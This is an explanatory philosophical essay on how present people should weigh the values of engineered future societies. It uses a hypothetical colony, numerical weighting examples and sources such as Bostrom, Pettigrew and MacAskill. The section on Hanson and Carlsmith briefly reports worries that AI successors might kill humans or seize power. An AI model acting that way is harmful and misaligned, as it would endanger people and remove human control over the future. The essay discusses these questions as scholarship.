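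However, a judge can easily pass this test and still oppose the colony. The judge can say that a little less possessiveness might be better and that the best amount lies somewhere between ours and none, whereas the founders reduced the wish to nothing. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less conclusive about very large changes, since a wide range of amounts is more likely than a narrow one to contain an amount that is better than those around it.

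They also offer a *double* reversal test, which deals with the drawbacks of changing. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to cause mild brain damage, and people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this, which suggests that greater intelligence would have been good from the start.

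We can adapt this for the colony. Suppose a virus slowly makes everyone more jealous, so doctors give people a permanent treatment that keeps their jealousy at its old level. When the virus dies out, the treatment keeps working, and people mind much less than they used to when their partners spend time with others. A judge who would not want to bring the virus back probably does not think our present level of jealousy is ideal, while one who would miss the old jealousy should say what was good about it.

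The founders might fail a similar test. If they think it would be terrible for their descendants to have slightly less curiosity about medicine, they should explain why having no curiosity about the founding is an improvement. Bostrom and Ord also mention Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so his view may pass the test. A judge who objects to the founders' control over their descendants can pass in the same way if they also want ordinary parents to have less control over their children.

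Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, questions how much the test proves, arguing that favouring the status quo can be rational. He relies on G. A. Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things that already exist. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Job has good reason to prefer the first ten, and his preference doesn't come from overlooking some advantage of the others. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in human intelligence might similarly say that either would destroy an existing way of life. Nebel thinks this is a real reason, although stronger reasons may outweigh it.

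Nebel's argument does not justify every preference for what exists. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents or expense, and many people would see no reason to refuse merely because the British drive on the left now. Like Cohen's argument, Nebel's gives no reason to oppose a colony on an empty planet.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to restate the test and clarify what it requires people to prove. He also argues that they missed one way of meeting that requirement, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. It seems only moderately useful in the case of the colony. It can reveal that a judge has never asked whether human beings are too possessive, but it is much less help in deciding whether they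 should stop being possessive altogether.

### What people expect of future values

Some psychological research suggests that people also misjudge how much values will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports several studies, with more than 19,000 adults in total. In the study of values, 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten values, such as security and success, were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later.

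Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much people expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the last one. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. The researchers call this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have only just become the person they will remain.

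People may exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, the researchers used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, with a higher figure meaning less change. The figure was 0.52 for actual change, compared with 0.51 for the change that people in their own study remembered and 0.65 for the change that people predicted. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. The researchers had no similar data on values.

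They also asked 7,130 people about their tastes and the name of their best friend, assuming that people remember such things well. Again, people expected fewer changes in the next ten years than older people reported in the last ten. When we compare our attachments with the colonists', we may therefore be wrong to imagine that exclusive friendships last for life.

In *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), Christian Jarrett criticised the research for not following the same people to see whether their predictions came true. He noted that the survey they used as a check had measured personality with a different questionnaire. He also relayed the objection that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. For example, a woman might think security is equally likely to matter much more or much less to her in ten years. Her best single guess is her present rating, so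 she will seem to expect no change when she actually expects a large one. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to deal with this by asking another 1,163 people simply how much they would change "as a person", and the gap remained. But Jarrett pointed out that they did not do the same for values.

A later dispute concerned life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri followed American adults over time and found in 2019 that most had either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and his co-authors defended the claim that the illusion exists in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the disagreement came from two ways of measuring change. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average change is zero if direction counts and two if only size does. If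 both people had predicted no change, they would be right on average by the first measure and wrong by the second. Since life satisfaction is not a value, neither result is much evidence of how well people predict their values.

The illusion may also depend on where people live. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found cultural differences in data on about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans.

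All these studies asked people about themselves over a decade or so, while the judge is thinking about a whole society centuries away. Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton came closer to the judge's problem in *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017). In six studies covering politics, science and consumer tastes, they found that people expect others to come to share their views. This expectation was stronger than the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with us now. It appeared in several cultures and was strongest when people thought of their views as objective. A field experiment in the paper on political donations, with 660,542 participants, suggested that the belief can affect what people do.

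Expecting others to agree is sometimes rational. Somebody with good evidence that a bridge is unsafe should expect others to accept it once they see the evidence. But when supporters and opponents of the same politician both expect the future to agree with them, at least one side will be wrong. A judge may make the same mistake by assuming that the colonists of version A will eventually rediscover the value of privacy. The founders may have been just as sure that everyone would eventually see the value of dormitories.

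Experts can have similar blind spots. Danaher complains that studies of the future often predict enormous changes in technology while assuming that people will keep wanting much the same things. He accepts that it is hard to imagine caring about different things, but points out that historians and anthropologists manage to describe outlooks they do not share. A judge could start by listing five present-day values that future people may reject, with the best reason they might give for rejecting each. If the list contains only values the judge already dislikes, it probably reflects the judge's hopes more than any serious attempt at prediction.

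### Hanson, Carlsmith and artificial successors

The charge of parochialism also arises in a dispute about artificial intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson counts AIs among our possible descendants. A post on the forum LessWrong, *value deathism*, quotes him as thinking it "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. He has since argued that much of the fear of AI successors is partiality. He says a long enough future would bring strange values with or without AI, and people who would accept such changes in their distant human descendants should be less alarmed by them in AIs.

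The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in a 2024 series of essays. He took the charge seriously and warned against treating AIs as enemies merely because they are different. But he argued that people can fear AIs for what they might do, such as killing humans or seizing power, and would fear the same acts from other humans. People may also worry that AIs would fill the future with things that have no value for anyone, and this human worry need not be about human beings.

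By 2025, Hanson was also warning about changes in human values, which he calls cultural drift. He argues that cultures now compete too little to weed out harmful changes. His main concern is whether a culture can sustain itself, so he need not agree with Carlsmith. But his warning makes it harder to dismiss worries about our successors' values as mere partiality.

The dispute suggests also checking whether the verdict changes when someone else is responsible for the same conduct. We would object if machines drove people out of their homes, and just as much if our own grandchildren did it, so the objection is not parochial. Suppose, however, that a judge admires monks for living without private rooms but finds the same arrangement disgusting in the colony. The judge has to explain the difference by something other than the monks' vows, because the colonists' lack of vows is a reason to criticize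 only the colony's founders.

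## Weighing the values of the people who will live there

A judge whose case against the colony survives these checks may still want to count what the colonists think of their own lives. A father who dislikes his grown daughter's decision to join the army usually thinks her wish matters, and he thinks so because of a value he holds himself. Most of us hold some value of this kind, so a judge who starts from their own values, as the standpoint reply allows, may have a reason to give weight to values they don't share.

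This reason doesn't depend on the colonists being right. The father can give weight to his daughter's values because it is her life, even if he doesn't think she is a good judge of armies.

A judge can give the inhabitants' values no weight, some weight or all the weight. A judge who gives them none can still care about the colonists' health and comfort, but will ignore their opinion of dormitories. A judge who gives them all the weight ranks futures by how highly the inhabitants rate them. Founders who followed this rule would plan for whoever was easiest to please. If they could make their descendants love boiled turnips, they would have no reason to plant anything else. Complete deference also requires a value judgment, because the judge has to decide that people's satisfaction with their lives is all that matters about those lives.

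### Obligations to people who share our ideals

In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), the philosopher Martin Golding argued that we have obligations to future people because they belong to our moral community, and only to the extent that they do. They belong to it if they share our social ideal, which is roughly our idea of a good life. He defined posterity as generations with whom we "cannot expect in a literal sense to share a common life" (quoted in Partridge's *What Do We Owe Posterity?*, 1981), which includes the colonists but not our children.

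On this view, how much we would owe the colonists depends on how specific our ideal is. They share it if it consists of health, knowledge and friendship, but not if it includes a best friend and a door that closes. The view also shares a problem with Rorty's, because founders could reduce what they owe their descendants by designing them to have different ideals.

In a footnote, *Justice and Future Generations* accuses Golding of "an odd and undesirable form of relativism" but does not develop the charge. It could mean that, on Golding's view, two present judges would owe the same colonists different amounts if one liked communal life and the other did not.

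Partridge lists several reasons philosophers have given for denying that we have duties to posterity. One is that future people may not share our ideals. Others are that we don't know how many future people there will be or what they will like. Defenders of such duties reply that we are often just as ignorant about living people. It is wrong to endanger a stranger whose tastes we know nothing about, and it is hard to see why being born later should matter. Partridge adds that our descendants will need farmland, water and protection from radiation, whatever their tastes. The colonists will need these things too, so although Golding's test may explain why we hesitate to build them dormitories, it would not be a good excuse for poisoning their wells.

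Some people would give future people less weight simply because they live later. Economists usually discount future benefits. In Partridge's example, $100 ten years from now is worth $55.84 today at a discount rate of 6 percent a year. If we discounted people at that rate, a million colonists living 300 years from now would together count about a fortieth as much as one person alive today. Rawls, among others, rejected the idea that a benefit is worth less merely because it comes later.

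### Present attachments and future people

Samuel Scheffler also begins with what people value now, but he ends with a much stronger concern for posterity. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that philosophers have relied too heavily on an impartial duty to do good. He thinks we also have reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity to want humanity to go on, and that all of them depend in some way on what we already care about.

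Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. People who value a thing are also attached to it, feel distress when it is harmed, and see reasons to look after it. Nobody can be attached to a friend they have not met or a novel that nobody has written. He therefore agrees with G. A. Cohen that we have a special concern for valuable things that already exist, but he argues that this concern also makes us care about the future. Someone who loves string quartets will want people to be playing them in 2400.

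A present judge could care about exclusive love in the same way and hope that it lasts. But Scheffler points out that humans have always invented new ways of living, and that people attached to humanity will want this to continue too. Such a judge might welcome version A as one more invention and object to version B, whose founders made sure that nobody there would ever reconsider how they live.

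This doesn't settle how much the colonists' own opinion should count. Scheffler wants our successors to live in conditions that help them flourish, but the judge and the colonists disagree about whether people can flourish without exclusive love.

In a review, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objected that Scheffler mostly points out that future people already matter to us, whereas utilitarians explain why they should. She suspected that his reasons, if they are moral reasons, are much the same as the utilitarian ones. Scheffler could answer that people don't need a theory of the good to have a reason to help a friend. That seems right about friends, but it gives him little to say to a founder who feels no attachment to posterity and wants cheap labour.

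In an earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler made the more surprising claim that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die before long, and nobody treats this as an emergency. But in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people lose interest in much of ordinary life after humans become infertile. Scheffler thought we would also see such a future as a catastrophe.

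Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that this comparison is fallacious. The characters in the novel face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, so their despair doesn't show which is worse. Hiller compares the case to a traveller crossing a desert with apples and oranges but no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0. If the traveller loses the apples first, that lowers the value by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100, so the oranges seem ten times as valuable. But having only apples may also be worth 100, and then the apples would seem ten times as valuable if the traveller lost the oranges first. Hiller concludes that philosophers need social science to find out how much people value future generations. They would also need it to find out whether people would take any comfort in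 successors who had never wanted a best friend.

### A person as a group of selves

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, worked out a way to count both present and future values after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He summarises it in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an essay with the same title as his book. Whether he should take an umbrella on a walk depends on how likely rain is and how much he minds getting wet or carrying things. Deciding whether to become a parent is harder because parenthood often changes what people value. Someone who now prefers to stay childless may expect to be devoted to a child once it arrives, and it is unclear whether they should decide by their present values or their later ones.

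Emigrants face the same problem, since their values tend to move towards those of their new country. Pettigrew also mentions people who preferred varied friendships when they were young and now prefer an intense, exclusive romance. The colonists differ from us in roughly this way.

He proposes thinking of a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group until the next self takes over. It must give some weight to the values of future selves, because its decision affects them. If past selves made sacrifices for its benefit, it may owe their values some weight as well. It can also give its own values a little more weight than the others'. These constraints are loose enough that two people in the same position could reasonably choose differently.

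In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) applies these ideas to decisions people make with, or on behalf of, someone who has dementia. The judge's position is more like that of a person deciding for someone else, because the judge will never live in the colony.

### The colony in numbers

Suppose that present judges rate futures from 0 to 1, and give the colony 0.3 and an ordinary settlement 0.7. The colonists would rate their own way of life 0.9, and the ordinary settlers would rate theirs 0.7. Let *w* be the weight that a judge gives to the inhabitants' rating, which leaves 1 − *w* for the judge's own. The scores are:

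- colony: 0.3(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.3 + 0.6*w*
- ordinary settlement: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.7*w* = 0.7

The colony scores higher than the ordinary settlement when 0.3 + 0.6*w* is greater than 0.7, so *w* must be above 2/3. A judge can therefore give equal weight to their own values and the colonists' (*w* = 0.5) and still advise against the colony, which scores 0.6 against the ordinary settlement's 0.7.

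### From one person to many generations

Pettigrew says that whole societies face a similar problem when they try to shape humanity's far future. But the problem differs in several ways when the values belong to many generations.

Pettigrew has to live with the result if he adopts a child, but a judge who helps to found the colony can go on living behind closed doors. That may be a reason for the judge to give the inhabitants more weight than Pettigrew has to give his future selves.

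Generations also differ enormously in size. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes his idea of someone who lives every human life in turn. Even if humanity lasts only as long as an average mammal species, 99.5 percent of that person's experience could still lie ahead. If we weighted each side by its amount of life, *w* for the whole human future would be about 0.995, which is almost complete deference.

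The choice also affects who will exist. Pettigrew would still exist if he decided not to adopt. But Partridge, citing Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz, notes that our decisions about reproduction change which people will exist in the future. If only one settlement goes ahead, either the colonists or the ordinary settlers will never be born. In the calculation above, each group rates only its own home. Suppose instead that both groups rate both futures and count equally, and that the colonists give the ordinary settlement 0.4 while the settlers give the colony 0.3. The inhabitants' average is then 0.6 for the colony and 0.55 for the settlement. The colony scores 0.3 + 0.3*w* and the settlement 0.7 − 0.15*w*, so the colony scores higher only if *w* is above 8/9. This seems fairer in one way, but it counts the ratings of people who will never exist.

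The values of past generations might deserve some weight too, if we owe our ancestors gratitude for draining marshes and building hospitals. Suppose they would have rated the colony 0.1 and the ordinary settlement 0.6. If the judge gives their values a weight of 0.2 and reduces the weight on the judge's own values to 0.8 − *w*, the colony comes out ahead only if *w* is above 0.7, instead of 0.67. By the same reasoning, the colonists should give some weight to the founders' values, because the founders paid for the colony. But people who inherit a house don't usually think they owe it to the previous owners to keep the same decor.

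### Approval made to order

People who adopt a child may expect their values to change, but they rarely choose their new values in order to be pleased with the decision. The founders can choose the colonists' values for that reason. Suppose they alter the design so that the colonists rate their way of life 1.0 instead of 0.9, without changing the beds, the meals or the working hours. The colony's score becomes 0.3 + 0.7*w*, and it wins when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

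| Weight on inhabitants (*w*) | Colony, if colonists rate it 0.9 | Colony, if colonists rate it 1.0 | Ordinary settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A judge who uses a weight of 0.6 would reject the original colony and accept the new one, although the only difference is that the founders have made people more pleased with it. If judges count approval without considering how it was produced, founders can get a colony accepted by making people approve of it more.

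Founders could also use manufactured approval to make up for a worse life. Suppose they make the colonists work fourteen hours a day, which lowers our rating to 0.1, but design them to rate this life 1.0. The colony then scores 0.1 + 0.9*w*, which is above 0.7 when *w* is above 2/3, the same threshold as for the original colony.

An average can hide dissent as well. If the 980,000 colonists who approve rate their lives 0.91 and the other 20,000 rate theirs 0.41, the average is 0.9. The founders could raise it to 0.91 by designing a colony without dissenters, who are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

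These calculations assume that everybody uses the same scale. If the founders have made their descendants enthusiastic about everything, a colonist's 0.9 may express no more satisfaction than our 0.7. After that correction the colony scores 0.3 + 0.4*w* and never does better than the ordinary settlement, even with complete deference. A judge could look for signs of this by asking how the colonists would rate a cold breakfast or a toothache. If they give the toothache 0.8, their 0.9 for communal life is weaker evidence that they are satisfied with it. But the colonists might really mind toothache less than we do, and it is hard to tell whether they do or just use the numbers differently.

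### Limits on what counts

A judge could avoid rewarding manufactured approval by counting approval only when people have reached it through free inquiry. The colonists of version A have studied the founders' choice and argued about it, so their 0.9 would count in full. In version B, the judge would fall back on the present rating of 0.3 and reject the colony whatever the weight. But founders could still manufacture approval that survives inquiry, because even in version A they chose the wants that the colonists argue from. The rule could also be unfair to the colonists of version B, who are not to blame for their lack of curiosity. A judge who disregards their approval of the founders' design should still listen to their everyday complaints, such as about cold soup.

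A judge might instead ask what the colonists would say if nobody had altered their wants. The founders would then gain nothing by designing the colonists' wants, but only because the judge would be consulting people with ordinary wants like the judge's own, who would probably give the colony about the same 0.3 that we do.

A judge can also discount approval that the founders aimed to produce. If the judge moves the colonists' rating halfway towards our own, from 0.9 to 0.6, the colony scores 0.3 + 0.3*w* and loses at every weight. If the judge instead moves it halfway towards 0.5, treating 0.5 as neutral, the rating becomes 0.7 and the colony can at best draw. The result therefore depends on a number the judge picked. Parents also hope their children will like the life they give them, so the judge would have to discount many ordinary people's approval too, or explain why not.

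A cautious judge could count only the inhabitants' objections, so that their views could lower a future's score but never raise it. Founders would then gain nothing by creating ecstatic people, but they would still gain by creating people who never complain. And if we had underrated the colony out of prejudice, nothing the colonists said in its favour could correct us.

The best of these rules for the colony may be to compare the two futures by wants the founders left alone, such as the wish to avoid pain. Colonists who were often ill and had poor medicine would themselves call this bad. But this rule doesn't settle whether exclusive love is a great good, which may be what the judge most wanted to know. It would also fail if founders changed all of their descendants' wants.

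All these rules depend on something the judge already values, such as inquiry or relief from pain. The standpoint reply allows that, but a judge who uses one of these rules can't claim to have simply let the colonists decide. Still, some of the rules should be easier for the colonists to accept. The colonists of version A can see the point of inquiry, since they have used it themselves, and the colonists of both versions agree that pain is bad.

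### Locking values in

Mistakes in weighing future people's values are much worse if nobody can undo them later. MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in. Prospect explains his comparison with glassblowing, in which the blower can shape the glass only while it is molten. He thinks rival moral outlooks are still competing, but that at some point certain values could harden and shape the future indefinitely.

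The LessWrong forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* describes several ways this could happen. Most of the beings we create will probably be AIs whose preferences we can choose, and with enough technology people could also choose their biological children's preferences. Each generation might pass its values on perfectly to the next. People may also learn to alter their own beliefs, so a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. The founders of version B did something similar, but to other people and on only one subject.

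We might lock in the wrong values, as the long history of slavery suggests. MacAskill therefore proposes promoting reflection, empathy and moral exploration instead of a particular political or sexual morality. This is close to Williams's advice not to seal values into the future. On this approach, someone judging the colony would care less about finding the right *w* today and more about whether the colonists can change their way of life.

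Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that calling one's values open-minded and exploratory isn't enough if one shows little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree about ends and means. It adds that people who feel unseen tend to become indignant, and complains that MacAskill comes close to ignoring what future people may want. Some of the 20,000 dissenters, for example, might want a quiet village that keeps one religion for ever, rather than the founders' design or endless experiments. MacAskill could reply that they may have their village if their children are free to leave it, but the villagers may think that this freedom would destroy it.

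### Whether reflection would bring people together

If people would eventually agree after enough free reflection, a judge could defer to whatever they agreed on. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill works, considers whether people would converge on the correct moral view, and be motivated to act on it, after the arrival of AI that can match human abilities. This motivation is a wish to promote whatever turns out to be good. A colonist would have it if they were ready to give up dormitories on learning that dormitories were bad. Forethought does not expect this kind of convergence even under reasonably good conditions, with no early lock-in or similar obstacle. It rejects two reasons for optimism, that people already agree about a good deal and that morality has progressed until now.

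Forethought's summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives some of the reasons. If there are moral truths, people may still lack the motivation to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions, because ethics has many "free parameters". Two people might agree that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experience is best. Similarly, a judge and a colonist of version A can each reach a coherent outlook and still disagree about exclusive love. Forethought adds that false ideas may win because they spread well, or that evolutionary pressures may shape the future more than deliberate choices do.

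Very rational people might agree on what to do even if their intuitions still differed. Knowing that others had reasoned just as carefully, they might all be humble enough to defer to a survey of what everyone thinks instead of trusting their own intuitions. But founders who created a million people with the same opinion would be rigging the survey.

Another answer is that we may not need so much agreement. Convergence matters a great deal to people who want the best possible future, but Neurath's sailors can mend a leak without agreeing on a destination. Similarly, a judge and a colonist could work together to improve the colony's medicine while still disagreeing about love.

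Forethought also considers whether people who still disagree could compromise. Admirers of communal life and admirers of exclusive love might each settle a planet, and both would get much of what they wanted. Threats are one obstacle to such bargains, since somebody who cared little about suffering could threaten to create many miserable people unless the others gave way. The colonists also can't bargain before they exist, so somebody would have to represent them, and the founders would be an awkward choice.

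In April 2026, a contribution to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a Forethought researcher, described two camps that might disagree profoundly about what to aim for. One holds the "humanity forever" view that great futures have recognisably human values. To this camp, a future in which AI successors make the decisions might seem empty of what we now care about, however much moral reflection went into it. The other thinks a great future must be radically different from humanity today, including in its values. Both want to avoid obvious catastrophes, and they may be able to compromise. But someone who holds the "humanity forever" view would probably give very little weight to the approval of AI successors.

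Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep our options open. The founders could make such a commitment by designing their changes to wear off after twenty years unless a colonist signed a form to renew them. Colonists in version A would have to decide whether to sign, while those in version B would sign without wondering what the form was for.
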